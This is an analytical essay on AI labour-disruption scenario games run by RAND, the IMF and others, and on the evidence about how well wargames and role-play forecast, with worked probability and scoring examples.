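Windfall Trust reports that participants expected unrest to rise, fertility to fall and retraining to prove insufficient. The doubt about retraining follows fairly directly from the scenario, because a new qualification is less valuable when graduates can't find enough work either. The fertility prediction is harder to use because birth rates were already falling in many rich countries, and participants would have to say how much faster they expected them to fall.

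A snapshot also makes a slow change look sudden. Players who see 8 and 14 per cent side by side recognise a problem at once, while officials living through those years would get the 48 unremarkable releases. The exercise can therefore show what people would do about 14 per cent underemployment, but not whether they would have acted at 10. To find out, the organisers could give half the groups the snapshot and the other half eight half-yearly bulletins, asking after each bulletin whether the government should do anything. If most of the groups with bulletins waited until 12 per cent, a minister would see how a gradual rise can delay action, which the snapshot can't show.

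### RAND's 26 economic games

Between April 2025 and May 2026, RAND ran 26 games with players from government, business and civil society, using two scenarios, "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society". In the second, players acted as leaders of companies and civil society organisations, according to a summary of *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026). These roles suit the subject better than those of a Principals Committee, because employers decide whether to use AI and a cabinet can only influence them. RAND started and paid for the work itself, so outside donors had less opportunity to choose the topic than they did with Robot Insurgency.

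In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers very quickly and overwhelm the safety net. Shenk, Girven and colleagues conclude that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has. They consider a period when economic stability, social legitimacy and technical control of AI might all collapse.

"Every tool" is a strong claim to base on two-hour discussions. Players don't file benefit claims or wait for payments, so the games can't show at what point the system would fail. The pandemic provides some evidence on both sides. Congress acted quickly, adding $600 a week to unemployment benefits before American employers cut about 20 million jobs in April 2020. But many people waited a long time for the money because state offices couldn't process so many claims.

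An AI shock could be harder to handle. In 2020 few people disputed the cause, and most expected the jobs to come back. If officials spent a year arguing about whether AI was responsible, even the decision to act would be slow. If the job losses were permanent, support for workers would need funding for much longer.

Officials can test part of the players' warning with arithmetic. Suppose a state can process 50,000 new claims a week and receives 80,000. After ten weeks, 300,000 people are waiting, and clearing the backlog would take another six weeks even if new claims stopped. If a control team had the real figures and put them in the briefing, players could discuss how to fix a particular office instead of whether safety nets in general would cope.

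### The same AI at two speeds

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) held an exercise in December 2025 that tried to isolate the effect of adoption speed. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes two scenarios written with the Windfall Trust. In both, AI reaches the level of human experts within five years and can do most cognitive and physical tasks by the early 2030s. The designers took this capability path from the heads of leading AI companies, knowing it was much faster than the median economic forecast.

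In the "baseline diffusion" scenario, regulation, job protection, poor infrastructure and public hostility hold back AI adoption. In "runaway diffusion", firms face few limits, and human workers become optional in much of the economy. About 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts, working in six groups, first discussed what would happen if no government changed its policies. In another session, they then discussed how governments would respond. This order makes the results easier to judge because readers can see which problem each remedy was supposed to solve.

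Participants expected AI to raise output in both scenarios, by more in the runaway one. They disagreed less about growth than about who would lose from it:

| Area | Baseline diffusion | Runaway diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Licensing, unions and political protection shield older workers; younger ones face more displacement | Automation displaces workers across the economy |
| Migration | Some displaced workers move to countries that haven't automated their jobs | Rich countries need fewer migrants and have more reason to restrict immigration |
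| Public finances | Pressure builds gradually | Income tax receipts shrink as demand for support rises |
| Banks | Losses depend partly on failed AI investments | Unemployed households default on loans |

The prediction about younger workers affects the choice of indicators. A ministry that counts only layoffs would miss people whom firms never hired, so it would also need to track vacancies and young people's employment.

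But the two scenarios differ in more than speed. In the baseline scenario, investors lose confidence in AI in 2027, and companies that borrowed to build data centres get into trouble. Stricter laws also slow the spread of AI and directly protect existing jobs. If a group playing this scenario worried about banks, the reason could be the crash rather than slow adoption. The IMF could separate the two effects by adding the same crash to the runaway scenario.

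Each result also comes from a small number of people. Six topics under two scenarios make 12 combinations, so each group covered two on average. The view of migration under runaway diffusion, for example, may come from just seven or eight people. Different groups discussed different scenarios, so some of the contrasts in the table could be due to differences between the groups.

### From 2030 back to 2026

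In July 2026, the Partnership on AI and the Windfall Trust held a workshop that also used a slow and a fast scenario, but defined "slow" differently. In its slow scenario, AI itself improves at a decreasing rate and stays mostly in knowledge work. People lose hours and steady income, but headline unemployment stays too low to prompt a response. In the fast scenario, AI and robotics both advance rapidly, jobs disappear faster than new ones appear, and the owners of assets take most of the gains.

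The 46 participants split into an American and a global track. Small groups revised the organisers' draft recommendations, added their own, and voted for the most promising. Partnership on AI treats the votes as a snapshot of early support.

In the American track, the better-supported ideas included taxes on capital gains and corporate profits, wider collective bargaining, more generous unemployment insurance, and training through community colleges and apprenticeships. Participants also wanted public services that don't depend on having a job, and proposed expanding Medicare and Social Security to provide them because the fast scenario might leave no time to create new programmes. Participants in the global track favoured open-source AI models trained on local data, worker protections in government purchasing, a say for workers in how employers use AI, and international data on AI's effects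 on labour.

Participants in the two tracks disagreed most clearly about training. American participants generally gave it priority in both scenarios. Global participants more often thought it was mainly useful in the slow scenario, and preferred public investment and social protection if change came fast. Everyone wanted to capture some of the wealth AI creates, but global participants were especially wary of borrowing to fund programmes, because many countries already have heavy debts.

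Two proposals met strong resistance. Some American participants objected to the government owning shares in leading AI companies. In the global track, participants opposed pausing deployed AI agents to review their effects, and argued that governments should deal with the risks before deployment.

Some groups suggested automatic triggers that would expand unemployment insurance when an indicator crossed a threshold. Others replied that governments have only built this kind of policy after a crisis. The choice of indicator may be a bigger obstacle. A trigger set at 6 per cent unemployment would never fire in the slow scenario. It also wouldn't fire in the substantial case that Korinek and colleagues modelled, or even in their extreme case if wages adjusted freely. A trigger for slow adoption would have to use hours worked or earnings.

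The votes also depended on who attended. Roughly a third of the participants came from industry, so if each track had the same mix, a proposal could win two-thirds of the votes without any support from industry. Wider collective bargaining may have been one such proposal, and some versions of it need employers to agree. A breakdown of votes by type of organisation would show which proposals had support from both industry and other participants.

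Many participants doubted that the measures they discussed were big enough for the fast scenario. Their doubt deserves weight because people rarely volunteer that their own recommendations may fail. A high vote for a measure therefore shows that it was among the best ideas available, but not that the voters expected it to work.

### Stories and numbers at Threshold 2030

An earlier conference, Threshold 2030, combined scenarios with forecasts. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, and Metaculus, a forecasting platform, brought 30 economists, AI policy experts and professional forecasters to Boston on 30 and 31 October 2024. The designers varied only what AI could do by 2030:

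| Scenario | AI in 2030 |
|---|---|
| 1 | Better versions of 2024's language models, which still act mainly on human instructions |
| 2 | Systems that outperform people on 95 per cent of well-defined tasks but need oversight and struggle to combine tasks |
| 3 | Systems that outperform people at all cognitive work and can replace nearly any worker |

Participants began by writing accounts of each scenario. For the first, they described modest unemployment and lower wages in creative work. For the third, their accounts included 40 per cent unemployment and a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

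In their forecasts, participants expected much milder changes by 2030, with 6 per cent more physicians, 9 per cent fewer programmers, a rise of about 2 per cent in global unemployment, and almost no change in labour's share of income. They based these forecasts on their own beliefs about AI, not on the scenarios, so the two sets of answers don't contradict each other.

Suppose a forecaster sees a 5 per cent chance of 40 per cent unemployment and a 95 per cent chance of 5 per cent unemployment. The median forecast is 5 per cent, which does not reflect the risk of disaster. The average is 6.75 per cent, which looks like a mild recession. A policymaker would learn more by asking for the chance that unemployment exceeds 15 per cent.

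Adoption explains another part of the gap. Participants expected practical barriers to limit the spread of AI through 2030 even if capability rose quickly. The third scenario specified what AI could do, but they had to imagine how many employers would use it, and 40 per cent unemployment requires widespread use. If the designers had asked each writer for an adoption figure, readers could see how much of the unemployment came from the technology rather than the assumed speed of adoption.

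### Which measures survive a change of path?

Participants at Threshold 2030 found very little research on concrete economic policies for AI. The later exercises produced many proposals, some of which came up on both slow and fast paths.

| Measure | Barhoumi and colleagues | Partnership on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Taxing the gains from AI | Both paths, but without a blunt tax on robots | Agreement on the aim but not the method |
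| Wider access to AI | Both paths, through shared infrastructure or public models | Support in the global track for open-source models |
| Training | Recommended generally, with doubts about retraining people for shrinking occupations | Both paths for most American participants; mainly the slow path for global ones |
| Support that doesn't depend on a job | More urgent as adoption speeds up | Support in the American track, partly to prepare for the fast path |
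| Universal basic income | Only in more extreme cases | Not among the better-supported proposals listed |

Agreement across paths is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two exercises used different paths. In the IMF's slow scenario, AI can do almost everything, while in the July workshop's, AI progress is fading. A measure that suits both of the IMF's scenarios therefore hasn't been tested against a future with mediocre AI, where access to shared AI infrastructure, for example, would be worth much less.

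A measure needed only on the fast path may still require work now. Suppose the government needs three years to build a system that can pay every adult, and fast adoption would displace millions of workers within two. The government would have to start building before it knew which path it was on. If the system costs 1 unit to build, and being without it on the fast path would cause 20 units of harm, it is worth building whenever the chance of that path is above 5 per cent. The government could build the system without deciding to pay a basic income.

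The slow and fast paths might also occur in sequence. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* argues that supporters of retraining and of basic income describe different stages of a single transition. AI would first resemble a faster version of past automation, and deeper changes would come later, with overlaps between industries. If so, the training that global participants preferred on the slow path could come first, followed by the social protection they preferred on the fast one. Governments would then need to know when to switch, and the exercises provide no test for that.

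Specialists at Google DeepMind have studied the same problem without players. Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, evaluate eleven policies, including whether each is feasible and how well it would last across different scenarios. A technical paper with the same title covers 24 measures and levels of disruption from mild to a world almost without human labour. It recommends a "least regret" strategy based on a negative income tax, which pays people whose income falls below a certain level.

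If a negative income tax guarantees $12,000 a year and withdraws 50 cents for each dollar earned, a worker whose earnings fall from $30,000 to $16,000 because an employer cuts their hours would receive $4,000. A worker who loses all their work would receive $12,000. Ordinary unemployment insurance might pay the first worker little or nothing. A negative income tax therefore addresses both the hidden underemployment in the slow scenario and the mass job losses in the fast one, without needing a trigger.

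The scheme would still have to reach people and raise enough money. Barhoumi and colleagues warn that support schemes often have low take-up, complicated administration and stigma. A worker with irregular contracts might also wait months for a payment based on last year's income. On the fast path, the cost would rise while wage taxes brought in less. In the technical paper, an automated system of several AI agents assessed the measures, so the recommendation isn't the combined judgement of people who have run benefit schemes.

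### Who judged the proposals

The IMF's participants were well qualified to discuss tax revenue, interest rates and bank failures. They had less direct knowledge of how a hospital or a small manufacturer decides to use AI, even though their two scenarios differed in the speed of adoption. The ten institutions listed as taking part include no trade unions, ordinary employers or governments of low-income countries. The participants' view that poorer countries would gain less from AI is plausible, but nobody from those governments was there to dispute it or to say which policies they could afford.

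The July workshop included union representatives, whom the IMF exercise lacked, and its global track included guests from development institutions. They could judge whether workers would trust a training programme, but a vote can't determine whether a capital gains tax could pay for universal services. A public-finance team could estimate the revenue from each tax under both scenarios before the next workshop, so that participants would choose between programmes with known costs.

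The exercises also share people and organisations. The Windfall Trust ran the Washington discussion, helped to write the IMF's scenarios and co-hosted the July workshop. The Partnership on AI and Google DeepMind were represented at both Threshold 2030 and the IMF exercise, and RAND was also represented at the IMF exercise. The conclusion common to all these exercises, that safety nets should depend less on employment, may therefore reflect an idea that already circulates among a few organisations. Benefit administrators, payroll managers and labour inspectors could usefully test this idea, because they know how existing schemes fail and have had little part in writing the scenarios.

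## How well such exercises forecast

A minister who hears that players met a jobs crisis in a game will want to know how likely a real one is. That depends on how likely each adoption arc is, and on how likely a crisis would be on that arc:

P(outcome) = Σ P(arc) · P(outcome | arc)

P(arc) is the probability that AI adoption follows a particular arc. P(outcome | arc) is the probability of the outcome if it does. Σ means adding the products for all the arcs, which must cover every possibility without overlapping.

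Suppose the labour ministry's analysts add a medium AI adoption path to the slow and fast ones, and define a crisis as unemployment above 10 per cent within four years. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Arc | Chance of the arc | Chance of a crisis on it | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 50% | 2% | 1.0% |
| Medium | 35% | 10% | 3.5% |
| Fast | 15% | 60% | 9.0% |
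| All arcs | 100% | – | 13.5% |

Officials who play only the fast arc put the chance of a crisis at 60 per cent. This may be a good estimate for that arc, but a minister who treats it as a forecast will overstate the risk more than fourfold.

A game can inform only the second term, P(outcome | arc). The designers chose the arc before play began, so nothing the players do is evidence about its probability. But that probability, the first term, often matters more. If the analysts raise their estimate of the chance of a crisis on the fast arc to 80 per cent after the game, the overall risk rises from 13.5 to 16.5 per cent. If they instead double their estimate of the fast arc's probability after a survey of firms, and lower the slow arc's by the same amount, the risk rises to about 22 per cent. The ministry might learn more about its overall risk by paying for the survey than by playing again.

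Even the second term depends only partly on the players, because the control team decides how their policies affect unemployment. A result of six crises in ten runs would therefore describe only how those players fared under that control team's rulings.

Long stories are also unlikely to happen exactly as told, even when each step is likely. For example, a story might have six steps: AI agents become reliable, most large firms adopt them, junior hiring collapses, unemployment jumps, the government hesitates and a bank fails. If the steps are independent and each is 80 per cent likely, the chance that all six happen is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 per cent. Each step would need to be about 89 per cent likely for the whole story to have an even chance. A bank could also fail for other reasons, so 26 per cent is the chance of this sequence, not the overall chance of a bank failure.

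### Why detailed futures seem likely

People often judge a detailed story to be more probable than a vague one, although adding details can't make a story more probable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) tested this on professional forecasters in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. At a conference in July 1982, they asked one group for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another group for the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but the average estimate for them was about three times as high, at 0.47 per cent against 0.14 per cent.

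The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break in relations. Injects can likewise give players a reason to expect an outcome. An official who thinks a ban on workplace AI is very unlikely may find it plausible after spending half an hour on the payroll failure, even though such a failure is only one of the things that could lead to a ban.

Asking for counts instead of percentages can reduce the error. In another test, Tversky and Kahneman asked about heart attacks among people in a health survey. About 65 per cent of respondents rated a combination as more likely than one of its parts when they answered in percentages, but only 25 per cent did when they estimated how many people out of 100. Organisers could ask, "Of 100 countries on this arc, how many would have a jobs crisis by year 4?"

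Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. Each group then gave its imagined winner a higher chance than the other group did. Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1985) found that the effect can reverse when an event is hard to picture. People who tried to imagine a disease with vague symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it. A game may therefore raise players' estimates of the risk of a cyberattack on driverless cars more than their estimates of the risk of a slow loss of working hours, whatever the real odds.

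Imagining a technology can change whether people adopt it. In a 1982 study by Larry Gregory, Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter, some residents of an Arizona city heard about the benefits of cable television, and others imagined themselves enjoying those benefits. About 20 per cent of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47 per cent of the second. Similarly, executives who spend a day in a fictional economy where every competitor uses AI may then buy AI themselves, which would unintentionally make the scenario slightly more accurate.

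*Why Wargaming Works* (Perla and McGrady, 2011) illustrates the power of narrative with President Clinton's reaction to Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event*, which alarmed him more than the official briefings he had received on biological terrorism. He asked intelligence experts whether the novel was credible, and after a White House wargame in March 1998 and a special cabinet meeting, he asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism. But a novel contains no evidence about how likely an attack is, so asking the experts was the sensible part of his reaction.

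The most direct test of scenario exercises comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which draws on a project that ran for almost 20 years. According to Collins, experts rated three possible outcomes for each political or economic question, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position, and Tetlock compared their ratings with what happened.

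In his scenario tests, Tetlock asked experts about the futures of Canada and Japan, then had them think through more detailed ways each future could come about. The experts rated an outcome as more likely after breaking it into parts. An expert who had thought a break-up of Canada unlikely could find several plausible routes to one, give each a modest chance, and end up with a much higher total. The probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100 per cent. Because most of the imagined changes never happened, the exercise tended to make forecasts worse.

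The experts Tetlock called foxes drew on many ideas and usually forecast better than colleagues with one big theory. But scenario exercises were especially likely to make their forecasts worse, because they were good at seeing how a story might be true. Organisers who invite open-minded people may therefore be inviting those whose forecasts will suffer most.

Organisers can rescale players' probabilities to add up to 100 per cent. If a player gives a crisis 40 per cent, stagnation 35 and smooth growth 50, dividing each by 1.25 gives 32, 28 and 40. But a crisis that took up most of the afternoon will still have too large a share of the probability. Wargame players, unlike Tetlock's experts, have opponents who can block an attractive story, which might improve the forecast.

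### Role-play against the game theorists

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, and J. Scott Armstrong, a professor of marketing, tested whether interaction between players helps people predict real decisions. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) begins with Contact Energy, a New Zealand power company whose managers role-played their competitors in a newly divided electricity market. The simulated companies behaved so strangely that the managers ignored the result. One manager later told Green that the role-play had predicted what happened, and that ignoring it had come at some cost to the company.

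Green then compared three ways of forecasting six real conflicts, most of them disguised. Participants chose the most likely decision from a list. In the first method, 290 people read about a conflict and used their own judgement. In the second, 21 game theorists made 99 forecasts. In the third, which Green calls simulated interaction, 933 people, mostly university students, took part in 158 role-plays. Each read one role, met the people playing the other roles, and bargained for up to about an hour. Green treated each group's decision as its forecast.

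The role-plays matched the real decision 64 per cent of the time, against 37 per cent for the game theorists and 28 per cent for unaided judgement. One of the six conflicts did not suit the test, because everyone in the role-play sat on the same company's board and nobody represented its customers. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) dropped that case and added three conflicts of the types that game theorists had tried to predict in their own research.

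| Conflict | Random choice | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest over state support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players' pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Selling appliances in supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telephone company takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Investment in a new steel plant | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| One employee's pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
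| Iraq and Syria's 1975 water dispute | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

Role-play forecasts were the most accurate in all eight conflicts. If role-play were no better than the game theorists' forecasts, the chance of it beating them all eight times would be 1 in 256. Combining the groups improved accuracy further. The most common role-play decision was right in seven of the conflicts, while the game theorists' most common forecast was right in three.

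People with an interest in conflict did not expect this result. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, police educators and others to estimate each method's accuracy. The median estimates were 50 per cent for game theorists and 40 per cent for role-play. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, also tested structured analogies, in which forecasters look for similar past conflicts. These forecasts were right 45 per cent of the time.

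The most likely explanation is that one person working alone has trouble predicting how several people will react to one another. Earlier research by Armstrong had found that people forecasting alone were no more accurate when given the role descriptions, so the role-players probably gained from the bargaining rather than the extra information.

For six of the eight conflicts in Green's experiments, researchers wrote the list of possible decisions after they knew the outcome. Forecasters facing a live dispute have to write their own list and may leave out what eventually happens. The description of the takeover also drew partly on an article published after the deal. All three methods used the same material, so any hints should have helped all three, though perhaps not equally.

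Green found no sign that the game theorists had built formal models, and they made about two-thirds of their forecasts in under 40 minutes, so their poor results don't show that game theory itself fails. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory*, replies that the design favoured the game theorists, although he was Green's collaborator and not a neutral judge. Nine of the 21 game theorists skipped at least one of the original conflicts, and they may have skipped those they found hardest.

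Despite these doubts, this is much better evidence than most wargamers have, because Green compared methods on the same questions and published the failures. It supports using role-play to forecast a specific interaction between a few known parties. In the ministry exercise, role-play might forecast whether the unions would drop a strike threat in return for the consultation rule. Ten groups could play that negotiation in an afternoon, and the ministry could use the most common result as its forecast. Language-model players would make the negotiation easier to repeat, but they would first need to pass the same test against known outcomes.

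Predicting the share of firms using AI in year 4 is very different from predicting the outcomes of Green's cases, where the parties, the facts and the pending decision were already clear. That share results from thousands of decisions by firms that mostly never meet, and depends on prices, laws and AI systems that don't yet exist. A student can imagine being a nurse who wants more pay, but nobody has yet run a labour ministry through a change like the fast arc. Errors also accumulate. If an adoption story depended on three negotiations, and role-play had an independent 62 per cent chance of predicting each one correctly, it would get all three right only 24 per cent of the time.

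### Famous games that came true

Practitioners more often support their method with history. The best-known testimonial comes from Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the American Pacific fleet in the Second World War. In a 1960 lecture at the Naval War College, quoted in a Hoover Institution essay, he said that officers had played the war with Japan there so often that "nothing that happened during the War was a surprise". In other versions of the quotation, he made an exception for kamikaze attacks.

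Rocky Mountain Navy (2019), in *Wargame History*, takes a more cautious wording of Nimitz's remark from the historian Norman Friedman, in which he says that "someone or other" at the college had met everything "at one time or another". That is a much weaker claim over two decades of games, because no officer could have known beforehand which game to believe.

The surviving records show many misses. Of 106 interwar tactical games, 52 were against Britain, but no war with Britain followed. Many games centred on a decisive gun battle between lines of battleships, but the battle the officers rehearsed never took place in the Pacific war. According to a U.S. Navy history, carriers achieved surprise in mock attacks on Pearl Harbor in at least four major fleet exercises in the 1920s and 1930s, yet the real attack in 1941 also achieved surprise. The navy knew that such an attack could happen but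 not that it would come on 7 December.

The games may still have helped win the war, since officers can learn from a game that a plan is bad without learning whether the war will happen. In a 1933 game, only seven American battleships reached the Philippines undamaged, and players called a dash across the Pacific unfeasible. In later games, players advanced from island to island. Friedman (2018) argues in *Winning a Future War* that gaming made an enormous and perhaps decisive contribution to the navy's transformation.

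The Sigma games on Vietnam have a stronger claim to forecasting events. The Pentagon ran them from 1962 to 1967 with senior players, including National Security Advisor McGeorge Bundy and Air Force General Curtis LeMay. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) reports that the games repeatedly indicated that bombing would not defeat North Vietnam and that American troops would be there for a long time, even as the players, rules and scenarios changed.

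The Hoover Institution (2024) goes further, crediting the games with predicting the dates on which America would start bombing and land Marines at Da Nang. But in the September 1964 game, the President's order to send Marines in February 1965 came from the background that staff wrote before the players' first move, not from play. The scenario writers made an impressive guess, or perhaps drew on existing plans.

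That game also contained events that did not happen. In its background scenario, the Viet Cong's political wing set up a provisional government by January 1965, more than four years before it actually did. By the end of play, the American team was bombing China. A 1966 game started from the premise that a famine-stricken North Vietnam had agreed to wind down the war. People who remember the date of the Marine landing seldom mention these events.

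The finding about bombing is more valuable than the dates because it was conditional, describing what would probably follow if Washington chose a particular policy. Players kept reaching it from different starting points, though critics could still blame the adjudication. LeMay, Bundy and the Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, dismissed the games, partly because they thought the games gave airpower too little weight. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results went beyond McNamara to President Johnson.

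A correct warning may not have been enough to prevent defeat. *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, a later account in the CIA's files, describes a government committee that doubted from the start that bombing would work. The committee's game reinforced those doubts, but its members couldn't suggest another strategy that might have prevented a communist victory.

Millennium Challenge 2002, an exercise that cost about $250 million, is famous for the defeat of American forces by an invented enemy in the Persian Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who led the enemy side, sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid electronic eavesdropping, then attacked with missiles and small boats. The simulated attack sank more than a dozen American warships, including an aircraft carrier. The control team restored the fleet and restricted what Van Riper could do, and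 he gave up command in protest.

The game showed that a clever opponent could destroy an American fleet once, under that simulation's rules. That was a good reason to examine the fleet's defences, but it didn't show how likely such a loss was. Later writers nevertheless often cite the game as proof that Iran could destroy an American fleet. Robert Rubel, who chaired the Naval War College's wargaming department, warns about such upsets in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006). In one classroom game, a small force crippled a larger fleet after five lucky rolls in a row, which had a probability of about 3 in 10,000. Anyone who saw only that game would have a badly distorted view of the two fleets.

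The control team had a practical reason to restore the ships, since thousands of troops were waiting to carry out the rest of the exercise. But after the restart, a victory by the American side could no longer show that its original plan worked.

Crimson Contagion, the most recent of these cases, looks like an almost perfect forecast. Between January and August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran a series of exercises with other federal agencies and 12 states. In the scenario, a new influenza virus spread from China, made 110 million Americans ill and killed 586,000. COVID-19 appeared within months, and in March 2020 newspapers presented the exercises as an ignored warning.

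Crimson Contagion couldn't forecast a pandemic or its death toll, because its designers had chosen both in advance. Participants found that agencies disagreed about who was in charge, that money was short, and that the country would struggle to obtain enough medical supplies. Those findings proved correct, but officials could have checked them in 2019 by reading the rules and counting the masks. Dark Winter, a well-known American exercise of June 2001, was about a smallpox attack, and none has followed, so anyone who counts Crimson Contagion as a successful prediction should count Dark Winter as a failed one.

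Famous hits are weak evidence that wargames forecast well, because people choose them after the event. If a scenario contains 20 notable events, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of coming true, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will happen and a 61 per cent chance that at least two will. With hundreds of exercises to search, a journalist can find a close match for almost any disaster. To show that games forecast well, someone would have to list every event that a set of games had rated likely, count how many happened, and compare the result with that of a simpler method.

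### Do games predict anything?

Many practitioners would reject such a scorecard because they deny that games predict. Rubel argues that a wargame can never be truly predictive, since war depends on thousands of accidents that nobody controls. At best, a game produces "indicative" knowledge, which suggests possible events and possible links between causes and effects.

Perla and McGrady argue that a demanding game is valuable because it gives leaders experience of making decisions under stress, which can help in a real crisis even if the details differ. They contrast the navy's interwar games with a hurricane exercise that the Federal Emergency Management Agency held in July 2004. The scenario closely resembled Hurricane Katrina, which struck thirteen months later, but the exercise did not seem to have helped the agency respond effectively.

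Rubel's position is closer to Green's than it sounds. Rubel accepts that valid knowledge helps people choose better than chance, and that it is predictive to that extent. The Sigma finding that North Vietnam would endure bombing is knowledge of this kind, and so is a role-play forecast that nurses will accept a compromise. Both are claims about what people will do in given circumstances, and events can prove them wrong.

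Rubel borrows a distinction from the wargaming scholar John Hanley that helps explain where such claims are reasonable. A problem has *strategic* indeterminacy when its starting conditions are known and the outcome depends on the choices of competing players, and *structural* indeterminacy when important parts of the problem are poorly understood. Green's conflicts are close to the first kind and AI adoption is close to the second. Green's 62 per cent therefore does not support a game's account of the economy in 2030, although it may support the game's account of a single negotiation before then.

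Even where a game can inform a forecast, Rubel gives reasons to expect a bias towards conflict. Players tend to be more aggressive than real commanders because no lives are at stake, although players in RAND's political games of the 1950s were often cautious. Organisers can add to the bias. In a 2000 naval wargame, the directors pressed the small cell playing the national leadership to decide quickly, which let the commanders strike first and win easily. The organisers concluded that fast, networked decisions were very beneficial, but Rubel considers that conclusion invalid because the simulated political leadership was so unrealistic.

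Getting the same finding in several games doesn't always remove the bias. Rubel describes a military organisation that gave results more weight the more often they came up. The system mostly recorded senior experts' comments, and because the same experts attended one game after another, their favourite opinions gained weight each time.

Organisers of AI exercises also can't avoid forecasting by saying they don't do it. If they recommend a new payment system for displaced workers in an after-action report, they imply that the chance of needing one is high enough to justify the cost. In the earlier example, that chance had to be above 5 per cent. If they won't say whether the chance is nearer 1 or 20 per cent, nobody can check their forecast.

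### How a game could help forecasters

Forecasters need questions with a date and a clear answer, such as "Will the official unemployment rate exceed 6 per cent in any month before January 2029?" "Will AI disrupt the labour market?" is too vague, because the answer will still be open to argument in 2035. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* gives an example of a clear question from tournaments sponsored by American intelligence, in which forecasters had to say in September 2011 who would become President of Russia in 2012. Thousands of volunteers on one team made over a million forecasts about more than 500 such events.

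The tournaments used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probability of each possible outcome and what happened, counting an outcome as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the true chance of a jobs crisis is 13.5 per cent. A forecaster who gives that figure scores 0.04 if there is no crisis and 1.50 if there is one, for an expected score of 0.23. A player who leaves the fast-arc game believing the chance is 60 per cent scores 0.72 if there is no crisis and 0.32 if there is one, for an expected score of 0.67. That is worse than the 0.50 scored by someone who always says 50 per cent.

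Organisers can test whether a game has this effect by asking each player, before and after play, to estimate privately the chance of each arc, the chance of a crisis on each arc, and the overall chance of a crisis. Suppose a player begins with the figures in the table at the start of this section. After the game, the player raises the chance of a crisis on the fast arc from 60 to 65 per cent and leaves the other component estimates unchanged. The overall figure should rise from 13.5 to about 14.3 per cent. If the player now puts it at 40 per cent, the component estimates explain almost none of the increase, and the vividness of the game is probably the cause.

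Another precaution is to have players suggest the questions and people who didn't play supply the probabilities. Players may notice, for example, that the outcome depends on whether insurers agree to cover AI errors, which forecasters would otherwise have overlooked. The forecasters can then estimate the odds without being influenced by a day spent in a fictional crisis.

Forecasts that depend on a single arc are hard to score because the arc may not happen. If the fast arc has a 15 per cent chance, there is an 85 per cent chance that every forecast conditional on it will be void. Organisers should therefore include some questions about the next few months, such as whether the real employers' federation will support a consultation rule by the summer. Such questions are also the closest to the negotiations in Green's experiments.

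Games can also help identify early warning signs, which forecasters can use to revise the chance of each arc. Suppose players on the fast arc say they would have acted sooner if they had known that more than 30 per cent of firms were using AI in year 2. The analysts estimate a 5 per cent chance of adoption that high in year 2 on the slow arc, 40 per cent on the medium arc and 90 per cent on the fast arc.

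| Arc | Chance before the sign | Chance of seeing the sign | Chance after the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 50% | 5% | 8% |
| Medium | 35% | 40% | 47% |
| Fast | 15% | 90% | 45% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the first two probabilities in its row, divided by the sum of those products across all rows, which is 30 per cent. If the sign changes only the chances of the arcs, the overall risk of a crisis rises from 13.5 to about 32 per cent. The ministry could decide in advance what it would do at that level. The players identify a number worth watching, but the new probability depends on actual data about firms.

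Long-range forecasts can take decades to score. *Long range subjective probability* uses questions about national borders and nuclear weapons that Tetlock put to experts in 1988 and 1997, some of which nobody could fully score until 2022. These variables usually change slowly, which gave the forecasters a fair chance of being right. AI adoption may change much faster, so forecasts about it could be scored sooner, but past rates of change would be a less reliable guide.

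Testing whether a game improves forecasts also takes many questions, because the improvement from any single method is likely to be small. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent over a four-year series of tournaments. Suppose a game improved its players' average score from 0.30 to 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in the improvement across questions. Organisers would need about 170 independent questions before the improvement exceeded its margin of error. No single exercise could ask that many, but RAND, with hundreds of games, could ask every group the same few questions about its scenario and build up a record.

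No AI exercise appears to have published dated forecasts from before and after play and then scored them. Threshold 2030, which collected forecasts alongside its scenarios, came closest. The labour ministry could start with a single page of ten forecasting questions, each with a date. Players would answer them on arrival and again before the debrief, and a group that had only read the briefing would answer them on the same day. Someone outside the organising team would keep the answers until the dates had passed.
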